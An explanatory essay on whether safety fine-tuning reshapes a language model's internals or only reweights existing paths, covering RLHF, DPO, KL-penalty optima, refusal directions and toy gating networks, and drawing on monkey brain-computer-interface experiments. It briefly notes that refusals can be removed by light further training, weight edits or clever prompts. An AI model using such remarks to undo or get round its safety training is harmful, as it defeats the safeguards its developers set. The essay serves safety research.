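# Does safety fine-tuning reshape a model's computation or only reweight paths already inside it?

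## What safety fine-tuning does to a language model

Safety fine-tuning is the part of a language model's training that makes it decline harmful requests. It comes late, after the model has learned from an enormous body of text how to write, translate, program and explain things, including some dangerous ones. Developers then train the model on a much smaller set of examples until it refuses to give bomb-making instructions but still gives a bread recipe. Anyone can see this change in behaviour by typing in the two requests, but the change inside the model is much harder to see.

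A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. To write, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers run the model over a huge collection of documents and adjust its internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that really came next. A model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to behave as an assistant is called a base model.

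A base model continues text. Given "How do I pick a lock?", it may produce instructions, because on many web pages an answer follows the question. It may also produce more questions, because lists of questions are common too. The model was trained to predict the next token of a web page, which is a different objective from helping a user safely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), an early OpenAI paper on turning base models into assistants, attributes many of the faults of base models to this mismatch.

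### From base model to assistant

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard order of training as pretraining, instruction fine-tuning and safety fine-tuning. Instruction fine-tuning teaches the model to treat its input as a request and carry it out. It doesn't limit which requests the model accepts, so the model will attempt any task it is able to do if the instruction is clear. Developers add safety fine-tuning to set those limits.

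Actual pipelines are more complicated. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one in full. The Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate checkpoints along with the finished models, so outsiders can compare the same network before and after each stage. The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, then trained on a 100-billion-token mix of selected data ("midtraining"), and then trained to handle long documents. These three stages took about 47 days. The training after that took about nine days, including repeated trial runs at different settings.

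This pipeline mixes safety prompts in with other training data instead of giving them a separate stage. In the first round of assistant training for the smaller Olmo reasoning model, about 90,000 of 2.27 million prompts (about 4 percent) concern safety, alongside others on mathematics, code and chat. The midtraining data also contain instructions and worked reasoning, so even the base model has been trained on more than raw text. Both facts make it harder to isolate the effect of safety training by comparing a base model with a finished assistant. The differences reflect all the training in between, and safety is a small part of it.

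Safety fine-tuning covers any later training, on examples or preferences, that makes a model decline harmful requests, even if it isn't a separate stage. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) reports that most developers still do it after pretraining, and proposes moving it earlier, into midtraining, so that the model learns safety together with general reasoning.

### What signal each method gives

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with good responses and includes no examples of bad ones. Training raises the probability of every token in the response given the tokens before it. Pretraining uses the same procedure on different text. For a harmful prompt, the good response is a refusal, so training gives the model the correct token at every position, first "I", then "can't", and so on. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage, and contractors wrote the responses.

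Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on scores instead of target text. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict those rankings by giving each response a single number. The language model then wrote its own responses to about 31,000 prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely. The score applies to the whole response and doesn't show which words raised or lowered it. Which responses score highly depends on the priorities of the people who rank them. These contractors put helpfulness first when ranking responses for training, even if a request was potentially harmful, whereas safety training ranks refusals of harmful requests higher.

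A reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it learned from, and a language model that drifts far enough can find nonsense that scores well. Training therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty uses KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

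$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Suppose a response to a harmful prompt can begin in only two ways, with a refusal or with compliance. The starting model gives refusal a 10 percent probability and compliance 90, while the tuned model gives refusal 95 percent and compliance 5. The KL divergence of the tuned model from the starting one is $0.95\ln(0.95/0.10) + 0.05\ln(0.05/0.90)$, or about 1.99. It would be zero if the two models agreed exactly, and a shift from 50–50 to 52–48 gives only 0.0008. Swapping the two models in the formula gives 2.38, so the order matters. A language model produces a distribution at every token, so researchers can compute the divergence at each position in a response and see where training changed the predictions most.

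With the penalty in place, the ideal result of the training has an exact form. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out. For any two responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt $x$, it means that

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)}\; e^{(r_a - r_b)/\beta},$$

where $\pi$ is the tuned model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model, $r_a$ and $r_b$ the rewards for the two responses, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The odds between two responses keep their old value, multiplied by a factor that grows with the gap in reward. In the example above, if every refusal scores $5.14\beta$ more than every compliant answer, the odds of refusal rise about 171-fold, which is the move from 10 percent to 95. A response that the starting model would almost never give needs an enormous reward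 to become common.

The formula describes the tuned model's output probabilities as a reweighted version of the old model's. Many different internal computations could produce the same new probabilities, so the formula does not show whether fine-tuning reshaped the model's computation or only reweighted paths already inside it.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses the same formula to drop the reward model. Turned around, the formula gives the gap in reward between two responses in terms of how much more likely the tuned model makes each of them than the starting model did. The language model's own probabilities can then stand in for the scores. The training data are pairs, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, and training minimises

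$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each step pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down relative to the starting model, hardest on the pairs that the model still orders wrongly. So the model learns from a contrast, which supervised fine-tuning never gives it.

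Developers often combine these methods. The recipe in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) starts with supervised training on a mix of general and safety examples, followed by a round of DPO. For each harmful prompt in that round, the model generates three sampled answers and one refusal forced by a special instruction. Olmo 3 went through supervised training, DPO and then reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's average safety score was 64.8 after the supervised stage, 65.3 after DPO and 68.8 after reinforcement learning. Three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised it to 83.6.

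### Inside a transformer

Almost all the models in question are transformers, neural networks that process their input through a stack of layers. For each token, the network keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that can have tens of thousands of entries in large models. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from the current vector and adds it to the vector, which researchers describe as "reading from" and "writing to" the stream. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector into probabilities for the next token.

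Every layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens: an attention head, one of several that work side by side in a layer, copies something from the vector of an earlier token into that of the current one. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) then works on each token's vector separately. If $x$ is the vector at the start of a layer, then

$$\tilde{x} = x + \text{Attn}(x_{\text{all tokens so far}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = \tilde{x} + \text{MLP}(\tilde{x}).$$

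Each part only adds to the stream, so what one layer writes stays there for later layers to use unless one of them cancels it. Elhage and colleagues expanded very small transformers without MLP blocks into sums of separate paths, each running from an input token to the output. In full-size models, MLP blocks prevent such a clean split, so "path" refers more loosely to a chain of heads and MLP blocks that carries information from the prompt to the response.

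A language model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and they stay the same whatever the user types. Its activations, which include the residual stream, are the numbers it computes for a particular input. Safety fine-tuning changes the weights, which in turn changes the activations. A small change in the weights can change some activations a lot and others very little, so researchers need to measure changes in weights and activations separately.

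An activation vector is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction is a line in that space along which some property varies. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) finds a direction for refusal by running chat models on harmful and harmless instructions, averaging the activations for each group and subtracting one average from the other. Adding the difference to the residual stream makes a model refuse harmless requests. One model, asked for three benefits of yoga, replied that yoga could be dangerous. A single refusal direction is a simplification, though. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests and of requests beyond a model's abilities, and finds a distinct direction for each.

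A layer's weights form matrices, and a matrix $W$ turns an input vector $x$ into an output $Wx$. Fine-tuning adds a change, $\Delta W$, to $W$. The rank of $\Delta W$ is the number of independent directions in which it can push the output, and a low-rank update is one where that number is small. For a rank-one update, $\Delta W x = b\,(a \cdot x)$. The update measures how far the input lies along one direction, $a$, and adds that much of another direction, $b$, to the output.

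*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a training method. They froze the original weights and trained only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is the update. In GPT-3, a square matrix with 12,288 rows has about 151 million entries, and a rank-one update to it needs 24,576 numbers. They found that an update of rank one or two could be enough to adapt the model to a new task.

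Later experiments support this for much of ordinary fine-tuning. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, low-rank training matched full fine-tuning on small and medium instruction and reasoning datasets, and rank one was enough for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. One reason is that the reinforcement signal carries little information. Ten thousand problems with 32 attempts each supply at most about 320,000 bits if each attempt yields one bit, while a rank-one update across an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million adjustable numbers. Low-rank training did worse than full fine-tuning when the dataset exceeded the update's capacity. None of these experiments concerned safety, and even a low-rank result for safety training would not settle the question, because a rank-one update can install a new detector as well as turn down something the model already does.

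### Why the inside matters

A base model might write working malware when the preceding text leads that way, while a safety-tuned version refuses. Training may have left the computation that produces the malware in place and only made a path that leads to refusal dominate. In that case, a cleverly worded prompt or a small edit to the weights might bring the harmful behaviour back. Or training may have changed the computation itself, so that there may be nothing intact to bring back.

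Refusal rates alone cannot distinguish these cases, because both models refuse. The difference matters most when a developer publishes the weights, since anyone can then modify the model. Refusals are easy to remove with a little further training, which is one reason to suspect that the first case is common. Neuroscientists have similarly asked whether a monkey that learns a new task produces new patterns of brain activity or reuses old ones.

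The answer may vary across the things a model does. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that the direction separating true from false statements was almost unchanged, but the direction for refusal was different.

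## What "reweight" and "reshape" mean

Take a toy network with two internal paths, $A$ and $B$. For a request $x$ it computes

$$\text{output}(x) = g_1 A(x) + g_2 B(x).$$

The network answers if the output is positive and refuses if it is negative. Path $A$ pushes towards an answer. Path $B$ pushes towards a refusal, since pretraining text also contains people declining to help. The gains, $g_1$ and $g_2$, set how strongly each path counts. Suppose $A$ gives 2 for both a bread recipe and a bomb recipe, while $B$ gives 0 for the bread and −1 for the bomb. With both gains at 1, the outputs are 2 for the bread and 1 for the bomb, so the base network answers both requests. Safety training has to make the bomb output negative while keeping the bread output positive.

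Reweighting changes the gains and leaves both paths unchanged. If training raises $g_2$ from 1 to 4, the bread request still scores 2 and the bomb request scores $2 - 4 = -2$. This works only because $B$ already gave different outputs for the two requests. If $B$ had given −1 for everything, no choice of gains could have separated them.

Gating adds a detector that sets the gains for each request. Let $d(x)$ be 1 when the request is harmful and 0 when it isn't, and let $g_2 = 1 + 3d(x)$. The outputs are again 2 and −2, and the gate would still separate harmful requests from harmless ones even if $B$ gave −1 for every request. The detector is new, but $A$ and $B$ compute what they did before.

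Reshaping changes a path itself. With both gains left at 1, training could alter $A$ so that it gives −1 for the bomb, which also brings the output to −2. Resetting the gains would restore the old behaviour in the reweighted and gated networks, where $A$ still gives 2 for the bomb, but not in the reshaped network, where it no longer does.

Gating is hard to classify as reweighting or reshaping because it builds something new but leaves the dangerous ability where it was. The gates can also contribute much of the computation. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studies networks whose paths are all linear, with gates that switch paths on or off for each input. No purely linear network can compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on, but a gated one with four linear paths can. The researchers set the gates by hand, so the network didn't have to learn the difficult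 part of the task.

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) describes a gate of this sort in three real chat models. An attention head in the middle layers starts the refusal, and later heads amplify it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that post-training largely creates such a gate, though the moral content it uses comes from pretraining. The gate's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its forerunner, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means an unrelated one.

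"Wrapper" is an older term for a small addition on top of an intact ability. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pretrained small transformers to count letters in strings, then fine-tuned them to count b's in strings that always had one more b than a's. A model could learn to count b's properly, or keep counting a's and add one. Models that had little practice counting b's in pretraining tended to take the shortcut. Removing 5 to 15 neurons from such a model restored its ability to count a's. Fine-tuning had added the "add one" step to an existing counting ability, so a wrapper is closest to gating.

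### Why behaviour cannot settle it

The toy networks give the same outputs on two requests, but networks that compute differently can match on every request. For any gated network with output $g_1(x)A(x) + g_2(x)B(x)$, we can build a second network whose gains are fixed at 1 and whose paths are $A'(x) = g_1(x)A(x)$ and $B'(x) = g_2(x)B(x)$. The two networks give the same output for every possible request, so no list of test prompts could tell them apart. Yet the second might compute $A'$ directly, without ever computing the old $A$ for a harmful request.

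Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much freedom this leaves in a two-layer linear network. The first layer turns an input $x$ into hidden activity $W_1x$, and the second turns that into an output. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$W_2 W_1 x = (W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1)x,$$

so the hidden activity can change from $W_1x$ to $QW_1x$ with no effect on the output. They even found weights for which the hidden activity of a set of items formed the shape of an elephant while the network did its task perfectly. The freedom shrinks if the network must tolerate noise in its weights, because its hidden activity then has to reflect the structure of the task. Real training may therefore favour some internal arrangements over others, but the outputs alone don't show which one it picked.

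Trained language models can differ in this way too. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) pretrained one small model on English and Korean and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on text in both languages until the two models' outputs nearly matched. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the oracle. When they then trained all three on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two. It had kept something from its earlier Korean training that its outputs hadn't shown. This experiment was about removing knowledge, whereas refusal training only has to stop a model from using the knowledge it has.

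Examining a network's internals doesn't guarantee a single explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to let them list every candidate explanation of a simple logical task. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour and several algorithms that fitted the same network.

### Four levels at which the claim can hold

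The claim that safety training only reweights a model can be made at four levels, and it may be true at one and false at another. For output probabilities, it means that the tuned model favours responses the base model could already give. For activations, it means that the same patterns occur in different amounts. For weights and circuits, it means that the same attention heads and MLP blocks do the same jobs at different strengths. The claim can also be about dynamics, the course the computation takes from layer to layer and token to token.

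Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, define the two terms by what happens to a model's activations. They look for a "chart", a small set of directions that captures most of the variation in the activations when the model shows some behaviour. Training rewrites the behaviour if the chart moves, and reweights it if the chart stays in place but either the model enters it more or less often or its effect on the output changes. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to show more or less of two behaviours, repetition and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). On a scale where 1 means an identical chart, the overlap with the base model averaged 0.939 after DPO and 0.745 after supervised fine-tuning. So the answer may depend on the training method, even for the same behaviour in the same model. The researchers acknowledge that finding the chart in the same place doesn't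 by itself explain what changed the behaviour.

Even studies of activations can measure different things. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial process with two hidden variables, then fine-tuned them on a task where only one of the variables mattered. They measured whether the network still represented the irrelevant variable, whether its decisions still depended on that variable, and how much of the variation in activity the variable accounted for. After supervised fine-tuning, the part of the irrelevant variable that bore on the next token was 98 percent as readable as in the base model, but the network's decisions were only 15 percent as sensitive to the variable. Reinforcement learning with a strong KL penalty reached the same reward and left the sensitivity at 100 percent. A researcher who measured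 only what the activations contain would have found the two networks much alike, even though the decisions of the supervised one depended much less on the irrelevant variable.

### The best outcome of reward training

The odds formula for reward training with a KL penalty supports the claim about output probabilities. To derive it, take one prompt $x$ and look for the distribution $q$ over responses $y$ that maximises

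$$J(q) = \sum_y q(y)\,r(x,y) - \beta \sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{\text{base}(y\mid x)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the base model. Now define a candidate answer,

$$\text{new}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\text{base}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \text{base}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r = \beta\ln(\text{new}/\text{base}) + \beta\ln Z$. Putting this into $J$ cancels the base model and leaves

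$$J(q) = \beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\, D_{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{new}).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $q$. The KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So $J$ is highest only when $q$ equals the candidate. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this short proof, which is well known in other fields.

Suppose the base model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.10, a refusal earns a reward of 1, compliance earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.2. The factor for refusing is $e^{1/0.2} = e^5$, about 148.4, and the factor for complying is 1. The weights are then $0.10 \times 148.4 = 14.84$ and $0.90 \times 1 = 0.90$, so the new probability of refusal is $14.84/15.74$, or about 0.94. Refusing every time would earn more reward, but the larger penalty would lower $J$ from 0.551 at the optimum to 0.539.

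If the base model had refused once in a thousand times, the same reward and penalty would raise its refusal rate to 13 percent. With the original 10 percent refusal rate and a heavier penalty, $\beta = 1$, the rate would rise to 23 percent.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an update of beliefs. The base model is the prior, the reward supplies evidence through the factor $e^{r/\beta}$, and the new model is the posterior. In the example, the reward acts like evidence that favours refusal 148 to 1. The paper also separates choosing a target distribution from reaching it, for example by training the weights or by filtering the drafts of an unchanged base model.

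In the worked example, the base model would write a response, and the filter would accept every refusal but accept a compliant answer only with probability $e^{-5}$, about 0.7 percent. After each rejection, the model would write a new draft. Refusals make up 94 percent of the accepted responses, as the formula requires. This takes about nine drafts per accepted response but leaves the base model's weights unchanged.

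Changing only how a model samples its responses can reproduce gains that people usually credit to training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) samples from a base model in a way that favours responses that already have high probability, roughly as if the probability of each whole response were raised to a power. Without further training, the base model reasoned about as well as one trained with a leading reinforcement learning method. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) connects this result with the formula. If the reward is the base model's own log-probability for a response, the optimum is the base distribution raised to a power, proportional to $\text{base}(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$.

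### A reweighted response can need new computation

The formula applies to whole responses, but a language model writes one token at a time. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the single-token version. A token's new probability is its base probability times the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the base model's possible continuations, rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. The tuned model therefore needs some estimate of how a response will end before it has written much of it.

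Suppose the response in the example begins with either "I" or "Sure". The base model starts with "I" 20 percent of the time and refuses in 40 percent of those cases. It starts with "Sure" the other 80 percent of the time and refuses in 2.5 percent of those. Refusals still make up 10 percent of all responses. The average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is about 60 after "I" and 4.7 after "Sure". Multiplying these averages by 0.2 and 0.8, then rescaling so the results sum to 1, gives "I" a new probability of 76 percent.

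The rest of the response changes too. The optimal model refuses 99 percent of the time after "I". It also refuses 79 percent of the time after "Sure", up from 2.5 percent. Shallow alignment, in which training mainly changes the first few tokens, would fall well short of this optimum.

A separate predictor can supply the missing estimate. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) steers a frozen base model with a value function, which predicts the reward that a partly written response will earn. A fine-tuned model has no such separate module, so its own weights must do an equivalent job. Training might reuse a harm signal that the base model already had, or it might build a new detector. Either change reweights whole responses, but the second also adds new computation to the model.

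### Does the formula show that training only reweights?

It is tempting to argue that the optimum is a reweighting of the base model, so training must only have reweighted the model. The trouble is that almost any new model passes this test. Pick any distribution $q$ over responses and define the reward as

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{q(y\mid x)}{\text{base}(y\mid x)}.$$

Then $\text{base}\cdot e^{r/\beta}$ is exactly $q$. Even if $q$ came from a network with a different architecture and different training data, it would still count as a reweighting of the base model, provided the base model gives nonzero probability to every response that $q$ can produce. Language models ordinarily do, because their final step gives every token a probability above zero. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on the same inversion.

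Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, extend the idea to supervised fine-tuning, with demonstrations in place of the reward. They therefore want a stricter test than the formula. Under this test, training has elicited an ability if the base model could have produced the behaviour in practice, within a realistic number of attempts, and has created one otherwise. A response with a base probability of $10^{-30}$ is possible in theory but would fail the test. The test makes "reweighting" more specific, though it still concerns what a model can produce and not how the network produces it.

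Once the reward is fixed in advance, the formula predicts that two responses to the same prompt with equal rewards will keep their old odds relative to each other. In the example, all compliant answers score 0, so at the exact optimum the 6 percent of responses that still comply would contain good and bad bomb recipes in the same proportions as before. The network would have to keep whatever it needs to write them. This is the best argument from the formula that the dangerous ability survives, but it is weakened by the fact that real reward models don't give every compliant answer the same score. Also, as compliance becomes rare, training on the model's own responses includes fewer examples that could keep those proportions fixed.

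Training may also lack the penalty. Li and colleagues note that most current reinforcement learning recipes set $\beta$ to zero, so the formula no longer applies to them. In their experiments, networks trained with a sufficient penalty kept the original odds between equally rewarded outputs. Without the penalty, most of their small transformers settled on one output from each equally rewarded group, and two Qwen3 language models exaggerated the base model's preferences by a factor of ten to twenty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early, once the model has moved a set distance.

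### What each reading predicts

The three readings can agree on every output and still lead to different expectations about measurements inside the model.

| Reading | Similarity of internals | Change in weights | Relearning speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Old paths respond to the same input as before; only their strength differs | Confined to weights that scale existing paths | Fast, because resetting the gains restores the behaviour |
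| Gating | Little change on harmless requests; on harmful ones a new signal appears and later layers differ | A compact addition that detects harm and controls the old paths | Fast, because disabling the detector is enough |
| Reshaping | Old paths respond differently to harmful requests, even with the refusal switched off | Spread through the weights that make up the paths | Slow, approaching a model that never had the ability |

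None of these measurements settles the question alone. A gate in an early layer alters the residual stream, so every later layer receives a different input and its activations change even if its weights don't. To test whether a path has changed, a researcher has to give it the input it used to receive. Vision scientists have met the same difficulty. *Asymmetric stimulus representations bias visual perceptual learning* describes a dispute over whether practice at telling images apart retunes sensory neurons or reweights the signals the brain reads from them. The findings of *Specific expertise from diffuse feedback* suggest that the two may be hard to separate, since changes in higher brain areas can alter activity in the visual cortex through feedback.

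Similarity scores can also mislead, because the matrix $Q$ can make two networks with identical behaviour look quite different inside. How different they look depends on which transformations the similarity measure ignores. Applying $Q$ can change the weights a lot without changing the function the network computes.

Relearning speed is informative only when compared with a control's. Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained small models to write stories, some with plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop including twists. The fine-tuning didn't fully work on one model, which still included twists in 44 percent of its stories, compared with 12 percent for a control that had never seen a twist in pretraining. After 30 steps of training to write twists, the first model reached 81 percent and the control 31 percent, widening the gap from 32 to 50 percentage points.

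Fast relearning, compared with such a control, is good evidence that something survived, but it can't distinguish reweighting from gating. To tell those apart, researchers need to look in the base model for a path that already leads from harmful requests to refusal. Slow relearning is harder to interpret. Li, Zheng and colleagues froze their fine-tuned networks and trained a new linear readout to recover a variable that the reward did not depend on. The readout took longer to learn when the variable accounted for less of the network's activity. When the variable's share had fallen 200-fold, the readout learned no faster than it did on an untrained network, even though the variable was still almost fully readable.

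## What monkeys can and cannot learn with the activity they already have

When a monkey learns a new arm movement, the activity of its motor cortex changes, but nobody knows exactly how that activity produces the movement. A brain-computer interface avoids this problem. Electrodes record from a group of neurons, and a computer converts the recording into cursor movement using a rule the experimenters wrote, so they know which patterns of activity would bring the cursor to its target. They can also change the rule so that success requires either patterns the animal already produces or patterns it doesn't.

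Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, tried both kinds of change with two rhesus macaques, J and L. While hardly moving the arm, the monkeys moved a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets around it and earned juice for each hit. A grid of 96 electrodes in the arm region of primary motor cortex supplied 85 to 91 usable signals each day. Each signal, which the researchers call a neural unit, counts the electrical spikes at one electrode, which may come from several neurons.

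### The intrinsic manifold

With 90 units, the activity at any moment is a point in a 90-dimensional space. The points don't fill that space, because neurons share inputs and excite or inhibit one another, so many of them rise and fall together. The low-dimensional part of the space that the activity normally occupies is the intrinsic manifold. Sadtler and colleagues estimated it afresh each day from a short calibration period, using the model

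$$u = \Lambda z + \text{noise}.$$

Here $u$ lists each unit's spike count over 45 milliseconds, relative to its average, and $z$ is a list of ten numbers called factors. Each column of the matrix $\Lambda$ describes a group of units that change together. The manifold contains every pattern that a mixture of the ten columns can produce.

The computer then moved the cursor in two steps. It used a matrix $F$ to estimate the factors from the spike counts $u$, then a matrix $K$ to compute the cursor's horizontal and vertical velocity $v$ from the factors. If we ignore smoothing over time, the familiar rule was $v = KFu$. For a within-manifold change, the researchers shuffled the ten factors before the second step, which gives $v = KPFu$ for some shuffle $P$. For an outside-manifold change, they shuffled the units before the first step, which gives $v = KFRu$ for some shuffle $R$.

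For example, suppose two units always rise and fall together, so that their usual patterns run from $(-3,-3)$ to $(3,3)$, and the familiar rule sets the cursor's speed to $u_1 + u_2$. If the rule becomes $-(u_1 + u_2)$, the monkey can still reach every target with its old patterns by using $(-3,-3)$ where it used to use $(3,3)$. If the rule becomes $u_1 - u_2$, every usual pattern gives a speed of zero, and the monkey needs a pattern like $(3,-3)$, which these units never produce. The real outside-manifold rules were milder, since the researchers picked ones under which the monkey's existing activity still moved the cursor somewhat.

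### Learning inside and outside the manifold

Each session began with the familiar rule, under which the monkeys hit nearly every target in about a second. The rule then changed for 600 trials with monkey J or 400 with monkey L, then changed back for 200. The analysis excludes sessions in which the monkey attempted fewer than 100 trials under the new rule, leaving 28 within-manifold and 39 outside-manifold sessions for J, and 14 and 15 for L. Nine of the eleven sessions excluded for J were outside-manifold, so if J was giving up on the harder rules, the analysis may understate how hard the outside-manifold rules were.

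To measure learning, the researchers combined the success rate and the time taken to reach the target into a single performance vector. Let $P_0$ be the average performance under the familiar rule, $P_1$ the performance in the first 50 trials under the new one, and $P_j$ the performance in a later block of 50. The amount of learning in a session is

$$L = \max_j \frac{(P_j - P_1)\cdot(P_0 - P_1)}{\|P_0 - P_1\|^2}.$$

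A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means a full return to the earlier level of performance. Taking the best block inflates the scores somewhat, but it does so for both kinds of rule.

Both monkeys learned the within-manifold rules much better, with p-values below $10^{-6}$ for monkey J and $10^{-3}$ for monkey L. Their performance on outside-manifold rules mostly stayed poor for the whole session. But the scores for the two groups of rules overlapped, and the monkeys learned a few outside-manifold rules readily. Sadtler and colleagues suggest that their simple task revealed only part of the true manifold, so some rules they classed as outside it were really inside. Such errors would shrink the measured difference between the two groups.

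When the familiar rule returned after a within-manifold session, the monkeys briefly did worse than before, which was another sign that they had learned the new rule. After an outside-manifold session they mostly did as well as before, which suggests that they had learned little. This difference was statistically significant only in J, though L's results were in the same direction. Neither monkey got better at learning new rules over the weeks of the study.

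The researchers checked whether the outside-manifold rules were harder for some other reason. Both kinds of change hurt performance equally at the start, and the old and new rules differed by similar angles in the space of neural activity. The researchers also estimated how far each unit would have to change the movement direction for which it was most active, and found no reliable difference between the two kinds of change. Hand movements were tiny in both conditions.

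The number of possible rules was harder to equalise. Ten factors can be shuffled in about 3.6 million ways and 90 units in more than $10^{100}$, so an animal facing an outside-manifold rule might have had far more possibilities to search. For monkey L, but not J, the researchers shuffled units in ten fixed groups, which gave both kinds of rule the same number of possibilities. L still learned the within-manifold rules better, so the size of the search can't be the whole explanation.

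### Old patterns for new movements

Monkeys could succeed under a within-manifold rule in several ways, because the manifold contains many activity patterns they rarely or never produce. The same laboratories later compared three possible strategies.

In realignment, activity shifts to whatever patterns work best under the new rule, including stronger ones that lie on the manifold but that the animal didn't use before. In rescaling, activity compensates for the change in each factor separately. If a factor used to move the cursor by 2 millimetres per unit of activity and now moves it by 1, its activity doubles. In reassociation, the animal keeps its old patterns but changes which movement it uses each one for, so a pattern that used to go with "up" might now go with "left".

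The researchers tested these predictions on 48 within-manifold sessions from J, L and a third monkey, N. For each pattern a monkey produced after learning, they measured the distance to the nearest patterns from before learning. The new patterns stayed close to the old ones, and the distances didn't differ detectably from what reassociation predicted. Realignment and rescaling both predicted many patterns far from the old ones. The activity also varied by about as much as before along the directions that moved the cursor under the new rule.

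Reassociation also explained why the monkeys, even after learning, took longer to reach the targets than they had under the familiar rule. Realignment would have made them considerably faster, while the best times possible by reassociating the old repertoire were close to their actual times. So the monkeys left parts of the manifold unused that would have brought them juice sooner.

Movements took over patterns that had belonged to other movements, so the data don't support the narrower possibility that each movement merely dropped the patterns that no longer suited it. The researchers did find a faint sign of realignment, which might matter more with longer practice.

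In the toy network with paths $A$ and $B$, the closest equivalent to reassociation would be a change in when each path affects the output, without a change in what it computes. This similarity is only in activity, though, and a repertoire of activity patterns can stay the same even when the connections that produce it change.

### What several days of practice can do

The limit on outside-manifold learning holds for a session of an hour or two. *Re-skilling the brain* (Bownds, 2019) describes a 2019 experiment in which Emily Oby and colleagues gave monkeys several days to learn. The monkeys began to show new patterns of activity, which let them control the cursor.

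The training went in small steps towards the final rule. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* (Feulner and Clopath, 2021) reports that Oby's team found two kinds of new activity pattern that contributed to the improvement. Some lay outside the old repertoire but still on the old manifold, and others had components outside the manifold. The manifold therefore limits what a monkey can learn quickly, but practice can move it. Sadtler and colleagues had expected something like this, proposing that within-manifold learning resembles everyday adaptation, such as adjusting to a changed tool, while outside-manifold learning resembles acquiring a skill.

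### A change that behaviour doesn't show

Learning a new rule can also alter the activity monkeys use for an old one. Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024), in *Learning leaves a memory trace in motor cortex*, examined 43 sessions in which monkeys used a familiar rule, learned a within-manifold one and then returned to the familiar rule. Because the researchers knew both rules, they could compute how the activity from the last stage would have moved the cursor under the new rule.

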